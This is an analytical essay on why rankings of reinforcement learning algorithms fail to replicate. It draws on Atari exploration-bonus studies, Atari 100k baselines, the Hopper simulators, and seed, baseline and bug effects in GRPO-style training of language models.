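Researchers have good reasons not to retune baselines. They know their own method best and may tune someone else's badly, so using its creators' published settings can be more respectful. Using the same defaults also lets readers compare results across papers, which they could not do if every paper retuned Rainbow and reported a different score for it. Finally, defaults show the performance most users will get.

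Many new algorithms modify an old one and inherit its settings, which were chosen to suit the old algorithm. If researchers don't retune those settings, the bias favors the baseline instead.

These arguments are strongest when the new comparison uses the tasks and training length for which the defaults were chosen, and when the new algorithm is closely related to the baseline. The experiments on Atari support inherited settings in that situation. But Rainbow lost to SimPLe after a large change in training length, and PPO's usual settings failed after a move from one agent to many. The rule also has to be the same for both algorithms, which it isn't if the new one gets 50 tuning trials and the baseline keeps its defaults.

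Differences in expertise explain why tuning is unequal, but they don't make the resulting lead more informative. Kaiser and colleagues had expert help, and they thank two creators of Dopamine, the library that supplied their Rainbow program, for assistance with it. But the settings that overturned their result came from van Hasselt and Hessel, who had helped create Rainbow.

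## Choice of tasks and length of training

Rainbow needed new settings for Atari 100k because the ones that suit 50 million steps of training do not suit 100,000. Rankings can also depend on the choice of tasks and the length of training, so two studies with sound code, equal tuning and plenty of seeds can rank the same algorithms differently and both be right.

A ranking is false if it doesn't hold when someone repeats the comparison under the original conditions, with fair rules and enough runs. It is conditional if it holds in that repeat but changes on other tasks or at another training length. The published order of CURL and DER was false, because DER outperforms CURL on the same benchmark where CURL was reported to be better. A conditional ranking misleads only when people leave out the conditions, for example by shortening "explores better on this game" to "explores better".

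If a rerun uses only new tasks and ranks the algorithms differently, the old ranking could have been wrong, or it could have been right for the old tasks. Researchers can distinguish these explanations only if the rerun also includes the original test.

### Three games with three winners

One algorithm is unambiguously better than another if it scores at least as high on every task and higher on at least one. But in most comparisons each algorithm scores higher on some tasks, so the overall ranking depends on which tasks the researchers include and how they combine the scores.

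*On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) tests Rainbow with several exploration methods, which make the agent try actions other than the one it currently rates highest. The simplest, ε-greedy, takes a random action a small share of the time. CTS gives the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens, and NoisyNets adds adjustable noise to the network's weights. The table gives average scores after 200 million frames.

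| Method | Montezuma's Revenge | Space Invaders | Gravitar |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTS | 5,028 | 2,229 | 1,442 |
| NoisyNets | 2,435 | 9,719 | 1,338 |
| ε-greedy | 780 | 4,172 | 1,999 |

Each method ranks first on one game, and all three have an average rank of 2 across the three games. If a study used only two of the games, NoisyNets would have the best average rank on Montezuma's Revenge and Space Invaders, CTS on Montezuma's Revenge and Gravitar, and ε-greedy on Space Invaders and Gravitar.

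Counting head-to-head wins doesn't produce a ranking either. CTS beats NoisyNets on two of the three games, NoisyNets beats ε-greedy on two, and ε-greedy beats CTS on two, so the order is circular. CTS's lead over NoisyNets on Gravitar is small enough to be noise, but a circular order could occur even if the scores were exact.

Averaging the scores themselves does produce a ranking, but the ranking depends on how the games are weighted. Dividing each score by the best score on its game gives averages of 0.72 for NoisyNets, 0.65 for CTS and 0.53 for ε-greedy. Counting Montezuma's Revenge twice puts CTS ahead of NoisyNets, 0.74 to 0.66.

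### Exploration bonuses beyond Montezuma's Revenge

Research on exploration gave extra weight to Montezuma's Revenge, a game where points are so rare that an agent acting at random almost never earns any. After 10 million frames, Rainbow with ε-greedy averaged half a point.

Bonus methods make up for the missing points by training the agent on a modified reward:

training reward = game reward + β × bonus

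where β sets how much the bonus counts. CTS and PixelCNN are two ways of estimating N, the number of times the agent has seen a screen like the current one, and both pay a bonus of 1/√N. A screen seen four times earns 0.5, and one seen a hundred times earns 0.1. RND (random network distillation) trains one network to predict the output of another, fixed network with random weights. It predicts badly on unfamiliar screens, and the size of the error is the bonus. ICM (intrinsic curiosity module) pays for errors in predicting what the agent's own actions will lead to.

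Reported scores on Montezuma's Revenge rose from 6,600 in 2016 to 14,000 and then 400,000 by 2019, but the papers behind these scores changed several things at once. The best-known result for Random Network Distillation (RND) used 1.97 billion frames of training, compared with 100 million for the earlier count-based method, and the underlying agents also differed.

Ali Taïga and colleagues therefore gave every method the same agent (Dopamine's Rainbow) and the same 200 million frames. They tuned the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, as researchers usually do. The last column of the table gives the number of Atari games, out of 60, on which each method's final score was higher than ε-greedy's.

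| Method | Montezuma's Revenge | Gravitar | Solaris | Asterix | Games won against ε-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND | 5,199 | 1,246 | 1,684 | 18,773 | 25 |
| CTS | 5,028 | 1,442 | 1,623 | 14,856 | 18 |
| PixelCNN | 4,652 | 1,338 | 1,252 | 19,092 | 24 |
| ICM | 2,796 | 1,333 | 1,470 | 17,287 | 22 |
| NoisyNets | 2,435 | 1,338 | 3,025 | 42,993 | 44 |
| ε-greedy | 780 | 1,999 | 1,793 | 17,337 | |

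On Montezuma's Revenge, bonuses still outperformed ε-greedy, as originally published. But RND (2019) scored about the same as CTS (2016), so the apparent progress from older to newer bonuses did not hold up. The comparison is slightly unfair to RND, because its creators had combined the bonus with other techniques that contributed to its score. An earlier workshop paper by the team that ran this comparison, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), acknowledges this but suggests that the other bonuses might also benefit from those techniques.

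Researchers class six other games, including Gravitar and Solaris, as hard to explore because rewards are sparse. None of the four bonuses gave a visible gain over ε-greedy across this group, where bonuses should help most. On Gravitar, ε-greedy was clearly better than all four, and it had a higher average than any of them on Solaris and Venture.

The label "hard to explore" may be out of date. Researchers gave it to games on which DQN with ε-greedy had failed, and Rainbow is a stronger agent. Rainbow also replays surprising experiences more often, so it can learn from a rare reward without a bonus that sends it back to the same place. A bonus may therefore add little to Rainbow, and the older results showing that it helped DQN could still be correct.

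Bonuses can lower scores on easier games because they draw the agent towards novelty when it could be collecting points. CTS scored lower than ε-greedy on Asterix, Beam Rider and Space Invaders, though it did much better on Seaquest. Across all 60 games, a method that made no difference would win about 30. CTS won 18 and NoisyNets won 44, both too far from 30 to be plausibly due to chance, but chance could explain the counts for the other three bonuses.

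Tuning on Montezuma's Revenge might have made the exploration bonuses too strong for other games, so Ali Taïga and colleagues retuned CTS and RND on five easier games. Scores rose on those games, but neither method gained a general advantage over ε-greedy. Training for a billion frames didn't help on the hard games, though RND kept improving on Montezuma's Revenge.

### Rankings that change during training

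Training length had a much larger effect in the same experiments. On Demon Attack, NoisyNets ranked fifth of the six methods after 10 million frames, with 1,865 points to ε-greedy's 2,932. After 200 million frames it ranked first, with 48,635 points to ε-greedy's 19,737.

Other games show the same pattern as Demon Attack. NoisyNets scored higher than ε-greedy on 18 of the 60 games after 10 million frames, on 31 after 50 million and on 44 after 200 million. The better choice was therefore ε-greedy for short training runs and NoisyNets for long ones, so a study's recommendation would have depended on when it stopped training.

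Training on Atari 100k stops much earlier still, after 100,000 steps (400,000 frames), which is one five-hundredth of the usual 200 million frames. *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (Korkmaz, 2026) argues that research on this benchmark assumes, without stating it, that the best algorithms after 200 million frames are also the best after 100,000 steps, and are therefore the ones to beat.

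The leading algorithms at 200 million frames all learn a distribution of returns: C51, its more flexible successors QR-DQN and IQN, and Rainbow, which includes C51. Papers on Atari 100k therefore compared their new algorithms with versions of Rainbow. Korkmaz points out that these papers left out the dueling network, a simpler design from 2016. The dueling network estimates how good a situation is separately from how much each action adds, so one experience can improve its estimates for every action in that situation.

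In the Rainbow paper, C51 was ahead of a dueling agent after 200 million frames. Korkmaz ran seven older algorithms for 100,000 steps and got the opposite order by median human-normalised score, with the dueling network first (23.0%) and C51 second (9.4%). By mean score, the dueling network was third (29.2%), behind Double DQN (31.7%) and C51 (31.1%), although the standard errors are too large to separate the three.

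Korkmaz ran all of these baselines with settings from the paper on DrQ, an algorithm built on a dueling network. Nobody had tuned those settings for C51 or its successors, so unequal tuning may explain part of the gap.

### Did the dueling network beat the newer algorithms?

The table lists Korkmaz's dueling scores alongside the published scores of algorithms made for Atari 100k. Most of the published scores come from *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* (2020), which introduced SPR. The EfficientZero scores come from *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021).

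| Algorithm | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 14.4% | 44.3% |
| DER | 16.1% | 28.5% |
| CURL | 17.5% | 38.1% |
| OTR | 20.4% | 26.4% |
| Dueling network | 23.0% | 29.2% |
| DrQ | 26.8% | 35.7% |
| SPR | 41.5% | 70.4% |
| EfficientZero | 116.0% | 190.4% |

The 2016 design beats four algorithms that researchers had built or retuned for short training when scores are compared by the median, but only DER and OTR when they are compared by the mean. It is far behind SPR and EfficientZero on both measures, so the later progress on this benchmark did not come from leaving it out of comparisons. Because these scores come from different programs and test procedures, the four median wins justify running a proper comparison but do not establish that the rankings reverse.

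Korkmaz examines DrQ most closely. DrQ shifts the game screens by a few pixels at random during training, which gives the network more varied examples. Korkmaz's dueling network scored 11% lower than the original DrQ implementation but 15% higher than a second one, from Agarwal and colleagues, so whether DrQ improves on the dueling network depends on the implementation. Agarwal and colleagues note that the original code tests its agents under non-standard settings.

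Korkmaz contrasts the 11% with an 82% gain reported for DrQ, but the 82% is DrQ's lead over DER and the 11% is its lead over the dueling network, so both could be correct. The medians in the 2020 version of the DrQ paper, *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, give somewhat different leads of 66% over DER and 16% over Korkmaz's dueling network.

A bigger problem is that the DrQ paper reports a much lower score for the base agent than Korkmaz does. *Image Augmentation Is All You Need* gives a median of 5.8% for "Efficient DQN", which is DrQ without the shifted screens and uses a dueling network. Korkmaz reports 23.0% for a dueling network with what should be the same hyperparameters. Shifting the screens more than quadrupled the median if 5.8% is right, but added little or nothing if 23.0% is right. Korkmaz's paper does not explain the difference, and the claim that DrQ barely improves on its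 base agent remains unproven until someone runs both programs side by side.

### What the non-monotonicity theorem proves

Korkmaz also gives a mathematical argument that rankings need not carry over from long to short training. It starts from a result by Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error*. They study agents that estimate the value of an action as a weighted sum of d fixed features. The measure of performance is regret, the total return an agent loses over K episodes because it does not yet play the best policy. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the length of an episode, the best regret that any algorithm can guarantee is

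regret ≈ d√K + √d × I × K

The first term is the reward lost while learning d weights. It grows more slowly than the number of episodes because the agent gets better with practice. The second term is the reward lost because the features can't represent the true values exactly. The inherent Bellman error, I, measures how far off the features are when the agent looks one step ahead. More data doesn't reduce this error, so the second term grows in proportion to K.

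Suppose a small model has 10 features and an error of 0.01, while a large one has 100 features and an error of 0.0001.

| Episodes | Regret of the small model | Regret of the large model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 42,000 | 101,000 |
| 100 million | 3,262,000 | 1,100,000 |

The small model is ahead at first because it has fewer weights to learn. The large model overtakes it after about nine million episodes, once the small model's permanent error has added up.

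Korkmaz's theorem generalizes this. For any number of features, there is a smaller number, a pair of error levels and two thresholds for the amount of training such that the model with fewer features has the better guarantee below the lower threshold and the model with more features has it above the upper one. It is therefore wrong to assume that the order after long training must also hold after short training.

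The theorem is much less informative about Atari. It assumes episodes of fixed length and values that are linear in fixed features, whereas a deep network learns its own features. It also compares worst-case guarantees, and an Atari game may be far from the worst case. People also don't use the optimal algorithm, since Zanette and colleagues leave open whether a computer could run it efficiently.

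Korkmaz goes further and concludes that performance after long training gives no relevant information about performance with little data. That doesn't follow, because a proof that the order of algorithms can reverse for some problems doesn't show how often it reverses, or that the two orders are unrelated.

The proposed explanation, that bigger models need more data, fits only some of the results. The more flexible distributional algorithms did worse, as this explanation would suggest, with C51 ahead of QR-DQN and QR-DQN ahead of IQN. But plain DQN, which learns only averages and lacks the dueling network's extra branch, came last of the seven algorithms on both the median and the mean. If a small model were enough to do well with little data, DQN should have been near the top. The dueling design probably helps for some other reason.

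The paper's second argument has a similar gap. Korkmaz shows that if two actions differ in average return by ε, an error of size ε in one action's estimated distribution can put them in the wrong order, and that learning a distribution this precisely takes many samples. But an agent only needs to rank the averages correctly, and an estimated distribution can have the right average even if its shape is wrong.

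### One robot, two simulators

Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024), in *Can we hop in general?*, found that the ranking of algorithms can change even between two tasks with the same name and goal. The tasks are two versions of Hopper, in which a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forward without falling over. One version is from OpenAI Gym, a widely used collection of tasks, and the other is from the DeepMind Control Suite.

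The Gym robot receives a bonus for staying upright and another for speed, minus a small penalty for effort, and the episode ends when it falls. The Control Suite robot has an extra joint and receives a reward between 0 and 1 per step. If it falls, it stays on the ground and receives no reward for the rest of the 1,000-step episode, so an untrained agent spends much of its time in situations from which it learns little.

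Voelcker and colleagues trained SAC, MBPO and ALM with 30 seeds each. SAC learns directly from experience, while MBPO and ALM also learn a model of the environment. On the Gym version, MBPO and ALM matched or beat SAC. On the Control Suite version, SAC made only limited progress, and the other two earned no reward. With 30 seeds per algorithm, chance is not a plausible explanation for a gap between some reward and none.

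They suspected that the rule about falling caused the reversal, so they also tested the Gym robot without early endings. MBPO got worse, but SAC and ALM scored about the same. So the rule may explain MBPO's failure but not ALM's. TD-MPC2, another algorithm that learns a model, does well on the Control Suite task, so learning a model is not necessarily a handicap there.

A fourth algorithm, DIAYN, learns without any reward from the task. It searches for a set of behaviours that a second network can tell apart. Its creators had reported a variety of hops and other movements on the Gym version, but Voelcker and colleagues found that on the Control Suite version the robot fell into different poses and stayed there. Motionless poses are easy to tell apart, and without early endings nothing discourages them. The movements reported on the Gym version were therefore partly due to the task rather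 than to DIAYN alone.

The original tests of all four algorithms used the Gym version, so settings that suit Gym may account for some of the failures. A case study of one robot can't establish how often such reversals happen, but it does show that "good at hopping" describes the Gym results too vaguely.

### Judging specialised methods on their own ground

Researchers who build a method for one kind of problem can object that its results on other kinds are irrelevant. Exploration bonuses, for example, are meant for games with sparse rewards. CTS scored more than six times as high as ε-greedy on Montezuma's Revenge, and that result should matter to someone with a similar problem, regardless of how CTS did on Space Invaders.

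The objection is sound if the method's intended tasks are clear before the results are in. Exploration bonuses were meant for the seven hard games with sparse rewards, and they showed a clear benefit on only one. Narrowing the claim afterwards to "games like Montezuma's Revenge" would exclude the other six results, but the claim would then be useless to anyone who can't tell in advance whether a new game is like Montezuma's Revenge.

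A user who doesn't know what kind of problem they have also needs to know how much the method hurts performance when it isn't needed. CTS's losses on 41 of 60 games matter to that user, and NoisyNets is the safer choice for them even though it did worse on Montezuma's Revenge.

The scope of Atari 100k is much clearer, because anyone can check whether an agent has had 100,000 steps. An algorithm built for it has to beat the best available baseline at 100,000 steps, but not at 200 million frames, which is why the missing dueling network matters. The choice of games is less neutral. As Korkmaz notes, the 26 games are ones on which SimPLe or Rainbow had done well, so even a fair win there may not extend to the rest of Atari.

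Voelcker and colleagues argue that the field lacks tested descriptions of what its benchmarks represent. Labels such as "legged robot" group tasks by appearance, so they hardly distinguish the two Hoppers, which look almost alike. A more useful label would describe something researchers can measure on any task, such as how hard it is to find the first reward, and would predict which algorithms do well. Without such labels, a specialist's claim is safest when it names the tasks and training length on which the method won.

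## Reinforcement learning for language models

Researchers also use reinforcement learning to make language models better at mathematics and programming. A typical paper reports that an existing model answers more test questions correctly after training with a new method than it did before, or than it does after training with an older method. Reruns have erased or reversed a number of these improvements. Few seeds and weak baselines are again partly to blame, as are very short tests and the settings that control how a model writes its answers, both of which matter less in games.

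### How GRPO learns from checked answers

The model gets a prompt, such as a maths problem, and writes out a solution. A program compares the final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The whole solution is one episode, and each token (a word or piece of a word) is an action.

In this setting, PPO's second network has to estimate how likely a half-written solution is to succeed. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, trained such networks with ten seeds at each of several sizes and found that their accuracy varied sharply from seed to seed. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, does without this network by comparing answers with each other. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer gets the advantage

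A = (r − μ) / σ

where r is its reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If two answers out of eight are right, μ is 0.25 and σ is 0.43, so each right answer gets 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes every token of the right answers more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

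GRPO has dozens of variants, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes each as GRPO with one or two parts replaced. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares the best-known variants. Dr. GRPO omits division by σ, which changes the advantages in the example to 0.75 and −0.25. DAPO discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. Such small changes may well produce only small differences in scores.

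Benchmark scores for language models trained with reinforcement learning vary randomly for two reasons. Training runs with different seeds produce different models, and a single model's score varies from one test to the next because its words are chosen partly at random. Repeating the test gives a precise score for that model but doesn't show how models from other training runs would score.

### Tests with thirty questions

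Many papers test their models on AIME'24, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, so each question is worth 3.3 percentage points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models with 20 evaluation seeds each and found that scores varied by 5 to 15 points between seeds, most on the smallest tests. They recommend averaging at least ten evaluation runs on a test the size of AIME'24.

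The settings for generating answers matter about as much. Temperature controls how often a model picks a less likely word, and changing it moved scores by up to 15 points. Changing top_p, which rules out the least likely words, moved them by up to 8. The published results listed by Hochlehnert and colleagues used temperatures from 0 to 0.7 and from 1 to 64 test runs. Limits on answer length also lower scores, because a model that runs out of space doesn't reach its final answer.

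Scores can also depend on the computer used. The same model's AIME'24 score, averaged over ten runs, differed by up to 8 points across five computing clusters. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 4 points between the highest and lowest of five such averages. The evidence that testing software affects scores is weaker. One model scored 22.2% with one program and 17.7% with another, but each program was run only three times, so the gap could be noise.

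### Which gains survived

Hochlehnert and colleagues then tested released models with the same software and type of processor. They chose the best temperature and top_p for each model and used its proper prompt format. They averaged results over ten runs on AIME'24, AIME'25 and AMC'23, and over three runs on three larger benchmarks.

The table gives each model's gain over its starting point in percentage points and its size in billions of parameters. The R1-Distill models had already learned to reason by imitating solutions from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, while the Qwen models in the last two rows had no such training.

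| Trained model | Starting model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | R1-Distill 1.5B | +1.0 | +2.4 | −0.7 |
| STILL-3 | R1-Distill 1.5B | +6.0 | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| FastCuRL | R1-Distill 1.5B | +7.6 | +4.7 | +3.0 |
| DeepScaleR | R1-Distill 1.5B | +8.3 | +8.0 | +2.9 |
| Light-R1 | R1-Distill 7B | +0.7 | +2.0 | −0.6 |
| Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5 Math 7B | +7.3 | +0.1 | +15.1 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | Qwen2.5 7B | +16.4 | +15.7 | +19.3 |

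Of the models that started from R1-Distill, only DeepScaleR showed robust gains across the tests. The Open-RS models' reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests disappeared on retesting. Hochlehnert and colleagues also found no significant improvement for STILL-3 or Light-R1. The STILL-3 result is debatable because the spread between its test runs implies a margin of error of only about 5 points for its AIME'24 gain, but it gained less than 2 points on each of the other five tests.

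Reinforcement learning helped much more when the starting model had not already learned from a stronger one. Even so, Oat-Zero scored 79.4% on MATH500, below the 82.9% scored by the instruction-tuned version that Qwen's developers released. Open Reasoner Zero beat its instruction-tuned counterpart on five of the six tests.

Each row describes one released model from one training run. The re-evaluation shows that the released DeepScaleR model is better than its starting point, but not how often the same recipe would produce a model that good.

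### Starting models with scores that are too low

A gain can also look too large because the starting model did badly for avoidable reasons, such as the wrong prompt format. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for language models, comparing the papers' scores for the starting models with official scores or scores from Hochlehnert and colleagues. In most of the seven, the paper's score was so much lower that the real improvement was unclear. In several, the trained model scored below the correctly tested starting model.

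One of the seven, "Spurious Rewards", reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on MATH500 even when the rewards were random. From a starting score of about 49%, random rewards added 21.4 points and correct rewards added 28.8. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% for the same model before reinforcement learning. If the trained models' scores stay as reported, the gains shrink to about 6 and 14 points, and random rewards produce less than half the gain of correct ones instead of about three-quarters.

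After the audit's three authors published it on the forum LessWrong as *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, a reader objected that better test settings might also raise the trained models' scores, which would leave the gains intact. The authors replied that they could not check because, to their knowledge, the papers had not released the trained models. They also narrowed their main point to asking whether the training improves reasoning if better test settings alone can raise accuracy. The audit is therefore good evidence that the gains were unproven, but it doesn't establish that they were zero.

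The random-reward result may not be general. "Spurious Rewards" reported that such rewards often failed on other model families. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested GRPO on a choice between two equally good actions and found that it drifted towards whichever the model already preferred, while a simpler algorithm did not. Random rewards could therefore strengthen useful behaviour that a model already favours. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage or Method?*, likewise link several surprising results of this kind to how well the model already suits the task.

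Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, provide much stronger evidence of a reversal, because they found and fixed the fault. The usual method is to train a model to imitate worked solutions (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) and then apply reinforcement learning. Several papers had reported that "mixed-policy" methods, which combine the two stages, do better.

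Many of those papers used SFT baselines trained with faulty software. To save memory, the program splits each batch of examples into small parts and should add up the corrections from every part before updating the model. In one common configuration of the DeepSpeed library, a bug caused the program to apply only the corrections from the first part. A second bug weighted solutions of different lengths incorrectly. The mixed-policy methods used other software without the DeepSpeed bug. Fixing both bugs raised the SFT model's average score from 48.3 to 54.0, and the DeepSpeed fix accounted for 5.1 of those points.

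With a sound first stage, the usual recipe averaged 57.0 on six maths tests with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while the best of five published rivals scored 53.2. With Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 43.7 and the best rival scored 21.5. A version with a tenth of the reinforcement learning steps still scored 55.6 and used less computing than either of the two rivals whose computing the paper estimates, so extra computing doesn't explain the lead.

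Limozin and colleagues copied most of the competing methods' scores and reran only two methods, with one seed each. One competing method still led on three tests outside mathematics, 62.5 to 59.9. Mixed training might also help a model that has already had proper supervised fine-tuning, but nobody in this comparison tested that.

### A lead that depends on the seed

Which part of a claim holds up can depend on the training seeds. GRPO gives every correct answer in a group the same advantage, so a solution method that appears four times gets four times the credit of one that appears once. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (Cao, Wen and Chen, 2026) introduced Cue-GRPO to spread the credit more evenly. It sorts correct answers into clusters by the mathematical steps they use, and multiplies each answer's advantage by a weight proportional to n^(−0.8), where n is the size of its cluster. For clusters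 of four, two and one answers, GRPO splits the credit 57%, 29% and 14%, while Cue-GRPO's weights split it 38%, 33% and 29%, before some later adjustments.

Preserving rare methods should help most when the model can try a problem many times. Cao and colleagues therefore measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct, on 90 AIME problems. They trained both Cue-GRPO and GRPO with three seeds. The table gives Cue-GRPO's lead in percentage points.

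| Attempts per problem | Seed 42 (main experiment) | Seed 7 | Seed 123 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.0 | −0.1 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| 8 | +1.2 | +0.2 | −1.0 | +0.1 |
| 64 | +2.1 | +1.1 | −0.1 | +1.0 |
| 256 | +4.4 | +3.4 | +2.3 | +3.4 |

On single attempts, Cue-GRPO leads only with the seed used for the main experiment, and the average gap is close to zero. With 256 attempts, it leads with all three seeds, and the 95% interval for its average lead is about 0.8 to 6.0 points. The paper's central claim therefore still holds, although the main experiment overstates the gain.

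The lead at 256 attempts is still only four, three and two problems out of 90, and many of these depend on luck. In the main experiment, Cue-GRPO solved eight problems that GRPO did not, but it got only 12 right answers in 2,048 attempts at them, so testing the same models again could change the count.

Cao and colleagues also reran GRPO incidentally, when they trained it again with seed 42 and the same hyperparameters for a separate set of experiments. It solved 37.8% of the problems within 128 attempts, compared with 41.7% in the main experiment. This 3.9-point difference is larger than Cue-GRPO's 3.0-point lead at 128 attempts. For this reason, Cao and colleagues advise against comparing scores across the two sets of experiments.

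A lucky random seed can inflate an algorithm's lead without changing the ranking. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) compares Dr. GRPO with a variant called Sign on GSM8K, a test of school-level arithmetic. Sign scored 93.6% with seed 42 but only 82.6% to 84.6% with four other seeds, while Dr. GRPO scored between 80.9% and 82.2% over seven seeds. Sign was ahead every time, but its lead was about 2 points without seed 42 and 11 points with that seed alone. On the harder MATH-500, Dr. GRPO had the higher average, 32.3% to 29.3%.

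### When GRPO collapses

Some runs fail completely. *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?* (Pant, Tonmoy and Fu, 2026) compares plain GRPO with two curricula that move from easy problems to harder ones. One curriculum follows a fixed schedule, and the other speeds up or slows down depending on how well the model is doing. The comparison uses a model with three billion parameters trained on Countdown, where it must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target.

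| Method | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Seed 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 43.2% | 47.0% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 26.4% |
| Fixed curriculum | 44.5% | 41.9% | 19.2% | 34.3% | 35.0% |
| Adaptive curriculum | 45.8% | 58.9% | 25.1% | 39.9% | 42.4% |

Plain GRPO would have ranked above the fixed curriculum, 45.1% to 43.2%, in a study that used only seeds 42 and 43. The order reverses when all four seeds are included, because plain GRPO collapsed on the other two.

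GRPO depends on groups that contain both right and wrong answers, which could contribute to such failures. In this experiment, the model generated four answers per prompt. If it solves a type of problem 2% of the time, all four answers are wrong in 92% of groups, and it learns nothing from those groups. Starting with easier problems would help it get past this stage.

The adaptive curriculum came first on all four seeds, but Pant and colleagues decline to call the result statistically significant because there were only four seeds and the results varied widely. They had also used seed 42 while tuning the curriculum's settings.

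### Evidence that seeds matter less

Several 2026 papers report gains that are much larger than the differences they report between training runs. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compares GRPO with a variant, VEPO, and *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) compares it with another variant, AVSPO.

| Comparison | Seeds per method | Lead over GRPO, points | Standard deviation between seeds |
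|---|---|---|---|
| VEPO and GRPO | 3 | 1.9 to 2.4 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| AVSPO and GRPO | 5 | 5.6 to 9.6 | 1.4 (AVSPO), 1.7 (GRPO) |

Both variants beat GRPO with every seed tested. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which compares three ways of filtering training data for programming tasks, also found the same order with all three seeds. The standard deviation was below 0.5 points for a model with 32 billion parameters and 0.7 to 1.0 for one with 7 billion. Shan and colleagues treat low sensitivity to seeds as typical of language models.

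One reason to expect this is that a game-playing agent usually starts from random weights, while every run of a language model starts from the same trained model and changes it only somewhat. Another is that averaging over several tests removes much of the noise. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), three runs of one model had a standard deviation of 0.2 points on the average of all tests but 5.1 on AIME alone. If two methods differ by 2.2 points and each is run with three seeds, the wrong-order formula for random seeds gives almost no chance of ranking them in the wrong order when the standard deviation is 0.5, but a 30% chance when it is 5.1.

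Large models are not always stable, though. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the accuracy of a fine-tuned model with 35 billion parameters varied by 7.7 points across three seeds, more than any change to the data or training recipe produced. The length of its reasoning barely changed. The method in *QLPO* (2026) gained 0.3 to 0.4 points of accuracy over GRPO, which is within seed noise, but it shortened answers by 27% and 49% on two models.

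Stable runs also can't correct for a weak baseline, and a clear win over GRPO doesn't show how newer methods rank against each other. With a 7-billion-parameter model, VEPO solved only 0.4 percentage points more of the problems within 32 attempts than AEPO, another recent method (95% interval −0.3 to 1.1).

### Many algorithms in one program

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) implemented 51 training methods in one program and compared some of them in about 240 runs. The table gives GSM8K scores at two model sizes for SFT and four methods that learn from preferences between recorded answers.

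| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% |

Nine of the ten pairs change order, which gives a Kendall's tau of −0.8. The ranking therefore depends on model size, as well as on the task and the length of training. Part of the reversal is due to formatting, because the test accepted only answers in a set format. At the larger size, SFT lost 3.9 points on correct answers in the wrong format.

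Li also tested DPO against 19 variants with five seeds each, and none was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. ORPO missed the strict threshold despite scoring 4.1 points higher than DPO, a gap of about 2.5 standard deviations, so the result is limited evidence that no variant improves on DPO.

The comparison of GRPO variants is harder to interpret. At 1.5 billion parameters, SGRPO scored 58.0%, GSPO 39.6% and CISPO 5.2%, while the untrained model scored 31.2%. Li calls the CISPO result a pathological failure and took the GSPO and CISPO scores from an early checkpoint. Shared code removes one cause of unfairness, but these scores still don't compare the three methods fairly.

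Li also found a bug in how the program passed on the seed, which made supervised and preference-based runs with different seeds identical. Their standard deviation of zero looked like perfect stability. After the fix, two DPO runs at three billion parameters had a standard deviation of 2.0 points.

### Whether the tests can separate methods

Better measurement won't help if a test leaves good methods no room to differ. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, checked this by training models with GRPO directly on the test questions, which is normally cheating. They compared the result with ordinary training by computing

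gap = (score after training on the test set − score after training on the training set) / score after training on the test set

A large gap between the scores of models trained with and without the test questions would mean that seeing those questions gives a real advantage. With reinforcement learning, the two scores for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the MATH benchmark were 74.00% and 74.04%. Across four benchmarks and two model sizes, the gap stayed between −0.8% and 1.1%. Training on only a tenth of the MATH training set gave 73.6%. With supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, the gap on MATH was 35%.

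Chen and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks can't reliably distinguish further progress. If cheating adds nothing, a better algorithm may have little left to gain. But it's also possible that models trained with GRPO learn general skills and don't memorise answers. The gap is also between two sets of training data under the same algorithm, so another algorithm could still score higher with both. And the benchmarks do separate some models, since training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on HeadQA, a set of medical exam questions, from 52% to 75%.

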